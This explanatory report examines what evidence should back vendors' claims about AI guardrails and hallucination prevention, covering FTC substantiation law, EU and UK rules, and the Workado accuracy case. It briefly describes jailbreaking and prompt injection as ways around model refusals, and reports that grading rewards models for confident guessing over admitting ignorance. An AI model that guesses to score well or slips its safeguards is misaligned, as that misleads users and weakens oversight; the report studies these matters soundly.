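# What evidence should back vendors' claims about AI guardrails and hallucination prevention

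## Guardrails, hallucination checks and what vendors say about them

An AI guardrail is a filter, classifier or rule set that checks an AI model's inputs or outputs and can block or change them. Vendors sell guardrails to companies that build on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They also sell products meant to prevent hallucinations, which are outputs stated as fact that are false or unsupported by the source text the system is working from. Vendors' claims about these products range from blocking a certain percentage of harmful content to providing legal citations free of any hallucination. The evidence needed for such a claim depends on what the product does and how buyers will understand the claim.

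### Why language models produce false and harmful text

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. In post-training, its developers use human ratings and test scores to make its answers more helpful and accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that both stages reward confident guessing. Most of them did the work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them gave the correct answer, the Production Guild of Great Britain, or said it didn't know.

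Hallucinations that originate in pretraining come from facts that follow no pattern. Spelling and grammar recur in every document, so a model learns them well. A stranger's birthday may appear once or never, but the model still has to produce a date after the words "was born on". Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often a model generates errors. They consider a mixture of texts, half valid statements from the training collection and half random errors, and use the probability the model assigns to each text to sort the valid statements from the errors. The model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice the rate of mistakes in this sorting. For arbitrary facts, this means that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if every sentence it learned from was true. Models rarely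 make errors about country capitals, because these appear often in the training text.

Post-training should fix this but only partly does. Most benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's own models on short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%, so it scores slightly higher on accuracy alone.

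*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations for hallucination. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input, so vendors have to manage and disclose hallucination because they cannot eliminate it. The second is that the human raters used in post-training tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI holds that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can always abstain. It disagrees with Xu and colleagues partly over definitions. They count "I don't know" in place of the right answer as a mismatch with the truth, while OpenAI does not count it as an error.

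Models can produce harmful text because their training data includes abuse, fraud scripts and dangerous instructions, and a model that has learned to follow requests will follow bad ones. Developers train their models to refuse, but users look for wording that gets around the refusals, which is called jailbreaking. In a related attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document that the model will read. Developers therefore also add filters around the model and monitor it after release. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth, in which each layer limits the damage when another fails. Guardrails are among the outer layers.

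### One request through a guardrail

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, works in a way typical of the field. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* product page gives the example of a bank that wants its customer assistant to avoid investment advice. Suppose a customer asks which shares to buy. As AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains, the guardrail first checks the question against every policy the bank has switched on. These may include filters for hate speech, violence and prompt attacks, lists of forbidden topics and banned words, and patterns for sensitive data such as account numbers. The checks run in parallel to save time. If any check finds a violation, the customer sees a message the bank wrote in advance, and the system discards any work the model has done on the question.

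If the question passes, the model writes a response and the guardrail checks that too. The guardrail can replace the whole response with the bank's message or mask part of it, such as a phone number. A response that passes every check reaches the customer unchanged.

Any of these checks can let a harmful message through or block a harmless one, such as a customer asking how to kill a direct debit. The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that the check catches, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that it wrongly flags. The bank sets the balance between the two errors by adjusting thresholds, and a stricter setting will generally raise both rates. AWS updates the models that power its guardrails without any action by the customer, so a bank's earlier test results may not apply to the filter it now runs. AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

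### How hallucination prevention works

Most products in this family start with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a chosen collection of documents, adds the relevant passages to the prompt and has the model answer from them. This helps because, as Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* points out, a model's own knowledge is limited to the public data available when its developer trained it.

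In legal research, the collection is a publisher's database. Wellen (2025), a vice president at LexisNexis, describes the company's version in *No Surprises*. The system runs each prompt through five stages, including a recency filter and a ranking of authorities, and flags any citation it cannot link to a source document so that a lawyer can check it by hand. LexisNexis has since added Shepard's Verify, a tool that confirms that a cited authority exists and is retrievable. LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) infers from that wording that the tool cannot confirm whether the authority supports the point it is cited for. Citations that lack this support are common in AI hallucination cases.

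Retrieval gives the model a source but cannot make the model stick to it, so a groundedness check compares the finished answer with the source text. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of a source that names London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan. If the user asks for the capital of Japan, the answer "London" is ungrounded, while the answer that London is the capital of the UK is grounded but irrelevant. The check scores each response for grounding and relevance, and the customer sets a minimum for each score. If both minimums are 0.7, the guardrail blocks any response that scores lower on either.

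What counts as support is a choice as well. In AWS's Classic tier, a reasonable inference that the source does not spell out lowers the grounding score. The Standard tier accommodates reasoning and conversational phrasing, so one answer can receive different scores under the two. (AWS also sells a check that tests answers against rules in formal logic.)

Some products correct a faulty answer instead of blocking it. Microsoft's correction feature flags an unsupported passage, can explain the flag, and revises the passage to match the source before the user sees the original. AI medical note-takers, which listen to a consultation and draft the record, do something similar. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from Abridge, one of the larger companies in that market, describes a patient who names Prozac and then corrects it to Lexapro, while the draft note keeps Prozac.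 One model flags the claim as unsupported and writes out its reasoning. A second system uses this reasoning to correct the claim, delete it or dismiss the flag. The clinician reviews the note before it enters the patient's record.

Khalil writes in *Hardening The Shell* that the rival note-taker Tortus takes an extra step, rerunning its checks on every proposed edit in case the edit has introduced a new error. Tortus also offers a delete-only mode, which cannot add a fabrication because it writes no new text, but some clinical context is lost.

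The last option is to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple form of this on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Otherwise, its first answer was used. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. How often a model should abstain depends on how serious a mistake would be. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer and an error earns none, guessing gives a higher expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A product can lower its hallucination rate just by answering less often, so its error rate is hard to interpret without its refusal rate.

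### Grounded output and true output

A groundedness check only compares an answer with a source document. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a customer asks a chatbot for the current interest rate. The chatbot answers 5%, the source document gives 4.5% "as of July 2024", and the system changes the answer to 4.5%. If the rate had risen to 5% since then, the system would have replaced a true answer with a false one because the false one matched the document. Microsoft advises customers in fields like finance to use the most recent sources they have. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reported at the launch that the company does not promise perfect accuracy from the feature.

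Ungrounded statements can also be right. In another of Abridge's examples, a conversation covers a patient's metformin dose and the monitoring of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. The note mentions diabetes although nobody said the word, but most doctors would draw the same conclusion. Abridge sorts statements into five levels of support, from "directly supported" to "contradiction", and separately grades the unsupported ones for severity. It concedes that clinicians may disagree over which inferences are reasonable.

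Vendors define "hallucination" differently. Wellen defines it by truth, as a citation, case or fact that sounds plausible but is not real. AWS includes departures from the source information, the conflation of several pieces of information, and invention. Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI* described outputs that "misalign with common sense or lack grounding data", which covers both truth and faithfulness to the source. Two companies could therefore grade the same hundred answers correctly by their own definitions and report different hallucination rates.

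### Five kinds of marketing claim

Some vendors make absolute claims. In November 2025 the page for LexisNexis' *Lexis+ AI* advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". The adjective covers only the linked citations, not the sentences around them, but a lawyer in a hurry would take it as a promise that the tool makes nothing up. The company renamed the product in February 2026, and by October the page for *Lexis+ with Protégé* described results as "verified and traceable", which is milder but still suggests that someone or something has checked the answer. AWS advertises "provably truthful responses". Its check compares a response with rules drawn from a document that the customer uploads, but most buyers would understand the phrase as truth about the world. At Tortus, Khalil offers a "safety guarantee" that "no unsupported content makes it into the final note". A hospital would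 take that to mean none at all, but according to the same post, 86% of notes are free of hallucinations after correction.

Numerical claims sound more modest and invite more trust. *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom*, from LexisNexis's main competitor, Thomson Reuters, credits professional-grade legal AI with "95%+ accuracy rates" and public AI tools with 60–70%. The article does not identify the test behind either number, so readers can't tell whether the figures apply to the sort of question their own firm asks. Other figures are detection rates, which measure only the share of errors a filter catches. Abridge reports "catching 97% of the confabulations", its word for unsupported claims, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* says its grounding checks filter "over 75% of hallucinated responses". If a clinic's draft notes contain 200 unsupported statements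 in a week, a 97% detection rate leaves six; if they contain 2,000, it leaves sixty. A buyer who wants to know how many errors will remain therefore needs the starting number too. A stated error rate for the output measures this directly, and a figure of this kind brought Pieces Technologies, a maker of clinical summaries, to the attention of the Texas attorney general.

As of August 2026, AWS offers a filter that "blocks up to 88% of harmful content" and a logic-based check that identifies correct responses "with up to 99% accuracy". An "up to" figure is a best result and is compatible with any lower one, but many readers will forget those two words and expect something close to 88% in their own application. AWS has also presented the 88% as an accuracy figure. In its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, the product "detects harmful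 multimodal content with up to 88% accuracy". Accuracy differs from the share of harmful content blocked because it normally also gives credit for harmless items left alone. If 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful, a filter that never blocks anything is 95% accurate on that set but catches none of the harmful messages.

Vendors that claim to outperform other products do not always say which ones. On Abridge's internal benchmark, its system caught 97% of unsupported claims and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o caught 82%. GPT-4o therefore missed 18% and Abridge 3%, which allowed Abridge to write that a standard model "misses six times as many confabulations". A few weeks later, the announcement for Abridge's *Hallucinations Webinar* (2025) described the company's technology as "performing 6x better than standard models". A hospital that saw only the announcement would expect notes with a sixth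 of the errors, but the white paper's comparison covers one step, detection, against one named model, on test data that Abridge assembled. Measured by claims caught instead of claims missed, the same result is an improvement of about 18%. Other comparisons give no figure. In *Why your legal AI needs more than the open web*, McConnell presents Thomson Reuters' assistant CoCounsel as having a "dramatically lower risk of hallucination", with chatbots trained on the open internet as the implied alternative. A law firm would gather that the difference is large enough to notice in daily work.

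General assurances specify nothing measurable. Abridge's home page opened with "Enterprise-Grade AI" in November 2026. The chief executive of LexisNexis Global Legal speaks of work that lawyers can "verify, defend and trust". Thomson Reuters' *Fiduciary-Grade AI* presents the phrase as a trademark backed by four principles: authoritative sources, data privacy, human expertise and reasoning that a professional can check. The company writes of the experts and content that support the standard, "This is not a marketing claim." Buyers will interpret such phrases for themselves. A hospital's purchasing department may take "enterprise-grade" to mean that somebody has tested the product for use at the hospital's scale, and a law firm may read "fiduciary" as a promise of the care that a lawyer owes a client. Both would be implied claims, which an advertisement conveys to a reasonable reader without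 stating them. The verb "ensure" can make an assurance more absolute, as when Microsoft invites customers to "ensure outputs are reliable, accurate, and grounded in data". Advertising law determines whether a phrase this broad needs evidence.

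## The legal test: evidence in hand before the claim is made

In the United States, a company must have evidence for an objective claim about its product before it publishes the claim. An objective claim is one that evidence could prove or disprove, such as "blocks 88% of harmful content". The rule comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in Section 5 of the FTC Act. In its policy statement on advertising substantiation, the FTC (1984) explained that buyers assume a seller has good grounds, or a "reasonable basis", for an objective claim, and would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the seller was guessing. A seller without a reasonable basis has therefore misled buyers, even if the claim turns out to be true.

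The FTC can challenge a claim in two ways. It can charge that the claim is false, which it then has to prove, or that the company lacked a reasonable basis for it, which depends on the evidence the company had when it published the claim. The second charge suits AI products well because the FTC can ask the vendor for its tests, whereas an outsider trying to prove that a filter misses 10% of harmful messages needs access to the filter and a large set of graded messages. The FTC requests the tests privately, by letter or, if necessary, by a formal civil investigative demand.

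### Six factors and one claim about drug doses

If an advertisement doesn't mention its evidence, and nothing else shows what buyers expect, the FTC uses six factors to decide how much evidence is enough: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. Suppose a vendor tells hospitals, "Our guardrail prevents hallucinated drug doses." The product compares each dose in an AI-drafted note with the transcript of the consultation and blocks the note if the two differ.

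The type of claim matters because buyers can check some claims more easily than others. A hospital will find out within days whether the software is easy to use, but it may never find out how many wrong doses got through, because an undetected error looks just like a correct entry. Saying that the software "prevents" these errors is also an absolute claim, since it means that none get through. Vendors need more evidence for both reasons.

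The product is safety software that runs on medical records. It has to handle specialties, accents and drug names that vary between hospitals, and its vendor may replace the underlying model at any time. A test on one clinic's notes, or on last year's version, provides little evidence about the product a hospital is buying today.

The consequences of a false claim could be fatal. With some drugs, a patient can die if a note records 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg. The advertisement adds to the danger because a doctor who believes that the guardrail prevents wrong doses has less reason to check them.

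The benefits of a truthful claim are a reason to ask for less evidence. If the guardrail works, hospitals and patients gain from hearing about it. Requiring evidence that only the largest companies could afford would stop smaller vendors from advertising a good product.

For this claim, though, the evidence is only moderately expensive. The vendor can collect a few thousand consultations, have pharmacists mark every wrong dose in the draft notes, and count how many the guardrail catches. That is far cheaper than the clinical trials drug companies run. Showing that errors are rarer than one in a million would cost much more, but a vendor that can't afford it can make a weaker claim than "prevents".

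The sixth factor would depend on the views of pharmacists, clinical safety officers and specialists in testing machine-learning systems, whom the FTC can call to testify. They would probably want tests on errors the model actually made, because errors a tester invents may be easier to catch. They might also want the notes graded by people who don't know what the guardrail decided.

The FTC gives no formula for weighing the factors, so a vendor cannot calculate in advance how much evidence it needs. Here, most of the factors favour requiring proper tests. The vendor could reduce the evidence required by rewording the claim. "Flags doses that do not match the transcript", followed by a measured rate, needs evidence only for the matching and the rate. A hospital that took "hallucinated" to mean "wrong" would also feel misled by the original wording. If a doctor says "fifty" but means "five",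 even a guardrail that matches transcripts perfectly will pass the wrong dose.

### When the advertisement mentions tests

When an advertisement refers to a particular kind of support, the FTC expects the firm to have at least that support, regardless of the six factors. Its examples are "tests prove", "doctors recommend" and "studies show". A vendor that writes "tests show that our guardrail prevents hallucinated drug doses" therefore needs tests that show it does. A sound engineering argument wouldn't be enough, though it might have supported a more modest claim that didn't mention tests.

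An exact figure can have the same effect. Most readers who see 97% will assume that somebody measured it. On this reading, Thomson Reuters would need a test that produced 95% to support its claim of "95%+ accuracy rates."

An advertisement may also imply more support than it states, and the advertiser then needs the support that readers infer. Abridge supports its claim to catch 97% of unsupported statements with a test on its own benchmark. If hospitals reasonably understood the figure as a result from live consultations, the benchmark alone would not be enough.

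### What counts as good evidence

The 1984 statement does not specify what counts as a good test. FTC orders against particular companies supply a standard, "competent and reliable evidence", which appears, for example, in the 2025 order against Workado, a seller of software that detects AI-written text. The phrase means tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate.

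This definition requires tests to be objective and competent but not independent, so a vendor's internal benchmark can qualify if the vendor did not design it to favour its own product. Customer enthusiasm does not qualify. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertisers, has criticised AI companies for basing productivity claims on users' impressions rather than measurements. Its decisions are not legally binding, and the FTC judges advertisements independently.

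For claims about health and safety, FTC orders often require "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The evidence must be sufficient in quality and quantity by the standards of the relevant field, and it must hold up when experts consider it alongside everything else that is known. A company cannot rely on one favourable study and ignore four unfavourable ones. For many claims about health benefits, the FTC expects randomised controlled trials. The dose guardrail probably would not need one, because its claim concerns errors in a document, which pharmacists can count. If the vendor also advertised that the guardrail reduces harm to patients, a count of errors in notes would not be enough to support that claim.

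### Evidence gathered afterwards

Suppose the vendor advertises its dose guardrail in January without having tested it. In March it runs a careful test, and the results support the claim. The vendor still broke the law in January, because it had no reasonable basis for the claim when it published the ad.

The March test may still help. The FTC may consider later evidence at three points. Before it issues a complaint, it may decide that suing over a claim now known to be true is a poor use of its resources. When it assesses the evidence the company had, it may use later work to help interpret that evidence. For instance, a January test on 300 notes might seem too small until a March test on 3,000 gives the same result. Finally, when it drafts an order against a company, it may narrow the order if the claim now appears to be true. The FTC has discretion at all three points, and it won't delay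 a case while a company looks for proof. Timing matters only when the charge is that the company lacked evidence; if the charge is that the claim is false, evidence from any date is relevant.

AI products complicate the rule because they change after launch. A test run in January supports an advertisement published that month. If the vendor replaces the model in June and leaves the advertisement up, it is making the same claim about a product it has not tested. The 1984 statement predates this kind of software, but its reasoning covers the case well enough. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, the lawyer Fleischaker (2026) advises companies to back present-tense claims with "present-tense substantiation" and to keep test records from the time they make each claim.

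### How the FTC reads an advertisement

A vendor needs to know what its claim means before it can gather evidence for it, and the meaning depends on how readers understand it. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material, so for the products covered here, materiality is rarely in doubt and most of the argument is over what a claim means.

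The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". If reasonable readers could understand it in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Any meaning the seller intended automatically counts as reasonable. The FTC can often determine what an advertisement implies by reading it, and in harder cases it asks for outside evidence such as a consumer survey. It accepts that firms will seldom have evidence for a meaning they never noticed, but it expects them to foresee reasonable meanings.

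In 2025, LexisNexis used the phrase "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read narrowly, this means that each linked citation leads to a real document. A lawyer might also reasonably take it to mean that the document supports the sentence that cites it. If so, the company would need evidence for both claims, and checking that the cases exist would cover only the first. The technical meaning of AWS's "provably truthful responses" similarly differs from its ordinary meaning.

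A seller doesn't have to answer for every misunderstanding. The FTC quotes a 1963 decision that it is not deceptive to sell American-made "Danish pastry", although "a few misguided souls" may believe it all comes from Denmark. The FTC also considers the audience, and judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. AI vendors sell mainly to professionals, but this standard may help them only when those professionals understand the technology. A doctor's training covers drugs, not machine learning, so there is no reason to expect her to know that "grounded" means consistent with a transcript. An engineer who buys filters for a living could be expected to know more.

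Small print does not reliably correct a misleading headline, because many reasonable people read only the headline. Telling the buyer the truth later, but before the sale, does not necessarily help either if the vendor first drew the buyer in with a deceptive claim. A vendor that promises "no hallucinations" in large type and gives an error rate six paragraphs down may not have corrected the promise.

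Some praise needs no evidence. The FTC generally does not pursue "puffing", which is exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, or subjective claims about matters such as taste or appearance. Whether a claim counts as puffing depends on context. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take the phrase literally. The FTC disagreed because the word "miracle" reinforced the inflated claims in the rest of the advertisement.

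For AI products, it helps to ask whether any measurement could show a vendor's phrase to be wrong. "Enterprise-Grade AI", which stands alone at the top of Abridge's home page, comes close to puffery because the term has no agreed meaning. McConnell's "dramatically lower risk of hallucination", written for Thomson Reuters, compares two rates that a researcher could measure, and it would be hard to defend if they were equal. "Fiduciary-Grade AI" falls somewhere between. Thomson Reuters ties the phrase to four principles and tells readers that it "is not a marketing claim", which makes it harder to argue that readers weren't meant to take it seriously.

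### Business customers and competitors

Most guardrail buyers are companies, and the rule covers claims made to them even though the FTC's policy statements refer to consumers. According to Fleischaker, many of the FTC's recent cases over exaggerated AI claims concern marketing to other businesses, and the same requirements hold "regardless of whether the audience is a consumer or sophisticated business purchaser". Sophistication can affect how a reasonable buyer understands a claim, but the seller needs evidence either way.

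The FTC has also revived a doctrine under which a company that gives others the means to deceive, such as sales scripts or brochures, is itself liable. For example, a guardrail vendor might give a chatbot company a slide that reads "99% accurate", and the chatbot company might show it to hospitals. If the figure has no support, the vendor and the chatbot company could both be liable.

Competitors can also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which covers false advertising as well. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), a competitor has to prove that its rival made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising and that the statement entered interstate commerce. It also has to prove that the statement deceived or tended to deceive a substantial part of the audience, that the deception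 was material, and that the statement injured the competitor or is likely to. If the statement is literally false, the court presumes deception. If it is only misleading, the competitor usually has to pay for a survey or expert evidence about how buyers understood it.

A competitor can sue over false advertising without waiting for a regulator to act. If it wins, it can recover its losses and the profits its rival made from the false advertising. It may gain more from a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes the advertisement down before the trial. Vendors that compare themselves with named products run the greatest risk. If Abridge's figures for GPT-4o were wrong, OpenAI would be the obvious plaintiff.

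The Lanham Act is weaker than the FTC rule in one respect, because a competitor must show that a claim is false or misleading, and it is generally not enough to show that the advertiser never tested it. Claims that cite tests are an exception. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a dispute over motor oil, a federal appeals court held that a competitor can defeat a "tests prove" claim by showing that the tests do not establish what the advertiser says they do, without proving that the underlying claim is false. Rivals can therefore challenge a vendor that cites a benchmark by showing that the benchmark does not support its claim.

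Customers cannot sue under the Lanham Act over a product they bought. The Supreme Court said in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that the law protects commercial interests such as sales and reputation, and does not cover consumers or businesses tricked into buying an inferior product. Misled buyers rely instead on contracts and state law, and their claims can be expensive for vendors. In May 2026 Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers who said it had advertised AI features before they were available.

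### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply its deception test to what AI products themselves produce. Earlier AI cases concerned deceptive claims that companies made in marketing AI tools, as the media advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out in its comments. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows an executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs".

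In the FTC's view, AI companies have implied to consumers that a chatbot is built to give the best answer its technology and budget allow. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal breaks that promise. The FTC's example, according to the advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), is a developer that trains a model to correct for "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question. A company may pursue goals other than accuracy if it tells users so clearly and prominently. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and the notice must be more visible the further the system departs from what users expect. Complying with state law is not a defence. The FTC singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it thinks could push companies to alter correct results to avoid unequal outcomes between groups.

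The FTC treats ordinary hallucinations differently because they come from technical or resource limits, and the implied promise was only to aim for the best output within those limits. When a chatbot invents a court case, it falls short of that goal, but its maker has not replaced the goal with another. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, calls this "a sensible limiting principle" and wants the FTC to expand it, although he thinks the wider theory goes beyond the 1983 statement.

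Under the exemption, a hallucination does not by itself make a company deceptive. But a company that advertises "hallucination-free" has made an express claim about results, and under the 1984 rule it needs a reasonable basis for that claim, whatever caused the hallucination.

The proposal also draws too sharp a line between a limitation and a decision. Kalai and colleagues argue that models hallucinate partly because developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. A developer that knows this and keeps the scoring because it improves benchmark results has arguably chosen another objective over accuracy. Guardrails pose the opposite problem because they alter outputs on purpose. A bank that blocks investment advice and shows the customer a message has disclosed what it is doing. A filter that silently removes a correct but unwelcome sentence looks more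 like the steering the FTC describes, although the agency says it is concerned with ideological aims.

Several groups opposed the FTC's proposal. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that consumers reasonably expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination, so a company that complies with them deceives nobody. It adds that only Congress can override state AI laws and has so far declined to. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), scholars at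 the libertarian Cato Institute, which is generally sceptical of state regulation, warn that replacing many regulators with one achieves little if that one still burdens innovation and expression.

The most detailed objections come from three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They first argue on free-speech grounds that developers choose what a model reads, which answers human raters reward and how it behaves, so there is no neutral version that the FTC could order them to return to. The groups imagine an agency telling newspapers that they have promised the truth and must change their editorial line or print a warning. They accept that individual statements can be right or wrong, but they think "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a language model's behaviour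 as a whole.

The groups then argue that the FTC doesn't meet its own standard. The agency says businesses must substantiate their claims, but it cites no survey, study or complaint data to show what consumers expect from AI systems. The FTC's footnotes quote xAI advertising a "truth-seeking" companion and Anthropic advertising a model trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The groups point out that these are different promises, and that customers can choose between them.

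This second argument is serious but not decisive. The 1983 statement lets the FTC infer an implied claim from an advertisement without a survey when the meaning is clear enough. Inferring one promise from an entire industry's marketing is much harder, and a court would probably want evidence that consumers had understood the marketing that way. The free-speech argument has little bearing on ordinary claims about guardrails. The same groups support FTC action against companies that misstate what their products can do, and they suggest that benchmarks could serve as evidence for claims developers already choose to make.

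The FTC's proposed policy statement has little legal force. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) describes a policy statement as the FTC's least binding tool, and a draft issued for comment carries even less weight. It also notes that the only real case among the FTC's examples is a conventional one, about a company that claimed its AI could replace human customer service staff. Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal. The 1983 and 1984 statements remain the better guide to what a vendor has to prove.

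### Proof of claims in the EU and the UK

In the EU, a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices covers misleading marketing to consumers, and a 2006 directive covers misleading advertising to businesses. Both let a national court or authority require a trader to prove that a factual claim is accurate when the circumstances justify it. If the trader produces too little evidence, or none, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate. As in the United States, the trader bears the risk of having no proof. But the directives do not make it an offence in itself to publish a claim first and test it later, so a vendor that gathers good evidence after publishing but before the authority asks for it is in a stronger position in Europe than it would be before the FTC.

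The UK's advertising code is closer to the American rule. Marketers must hold documentary evidence before they publish any claim that consumers are likely to regard as objective and that evidence could prove. "Consumer" here includes people who see an advertisement in the course of business, so the rule covers advertising to hospitals and law firms. A promise such as Khalil's for Tortus, that "no unsupported content" reaches the final note, would require documents showing that none does. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot fine anyone. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading claims to consumers, without going to court.

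The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, whose providers must disclose accuracy figures even if they don't advertise them. Article 15 requires a system's instructions to state its level of accuracy and the metrics behind it, and Article 13 requires them to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help judges research the law, as well as AI in many medical devices. A law firm's research tool or a shop's customer chatbot would not normally qualify, so the duty does not cover many of the products with the boldest claims.

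The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which moves the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

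## Regulators' cases on stated accuracy figures

Two American settlements concerned accuracy figures in AI vendors' advertising. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which makes AI summaries of hospital records, over its advertised hallucination rate. In 2025 the FTC settled with Workado, which sold a detector for AI-written text, over a claim of 98% accuracy. Like a guardrail, Workado's detector could miss text it should catch or flag text it should leave alone. Neither company admitted wrongdoing.

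### Workado's 98% detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sells software for writing marketing copy. By November 2022 its website also offered an AI Content Detector, which coloured each sentence of a text red, orange or green to show how likely it was to be machine-written. The tool was free within limits, and from September 2023 to August 2024 unlimited use cost $49 a month. Workado aimed it mainly at marketers, students and other writers, who could use it to find and rewrite sentences that sounded machine-made.

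The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado reproduces the company's advertisements. In one, Workado promised that its detector could tell human writing from machine-made text with "98.3% accuracy". In others, it said the detector could recognise text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

According to the FTC, Workado's tool used a free model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Workado had neither built nor trained the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, and had named it RoBERTa-academic-detector. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and used no blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

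The students then tested the model on texts it had not seen in training, and published results for academic writing, other writing and a mixture of the two. Workado took its 98.3% from the academic results. On other writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own. Its customers were submitting marketing copy, so the figure it advertised to them came from a different kind of text. Researchers call this difference between test data and the data a model is used on "distribution shift".

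The 53% figure needs some care, because the FTC used it loosely. In the complaint it is a detection rate, the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described 53% as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". Accuracy also gives credit for human texts correctly left alone, which is why the students' accuracy figure was higher. The complaint does not give the mix of texts in their test. If the test had contained 500 AI-written texts and 500 human ones, and both figures came from it, the results would have looked like this:

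| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|
| 500 AI-written texts | 266 | 234 |
| 500 human-written texts | 21 | 479 |

On these assumptions, the detector gets 745 of 1,000 texts right. It misses almost half of the AI-written texts but wrongly flags only about 4% of the human ones, whereas a coin toss would flag half. The comparison with a coin is fair for the top row, which matters to a marketer who wants to know whether AI-drafted copy will pass as human, but not for the bottom row, which matters to a student accused of cheating. Overall, the detector still falls far short of 98.3% on the texts that most of its users had.

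The FTC's announcement also attributed the 53% to "independent testing". The students were independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model.

### Seven kinds of test record

The settlement was a consent order that became final in August 2025 and runs for 20 years. Workado paid no fine, though each later violation could cost it up to $53,088. It had to email its subscribers about the case, and it must have competent and reliable evidence before advertising the effectiveness of any product for detecting AI-made text or images.

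The FTC's final *Decision and Order* requires Workado to have evidence sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" when it first makes a claim and every time it repeats the claim.

The order also lists seven kinds of record that Workado must keep about any evidence it relies on. The list does not bind other vendors, but it is the most detailed account in these cases of what a regulator would look for to support a claimed percentage.

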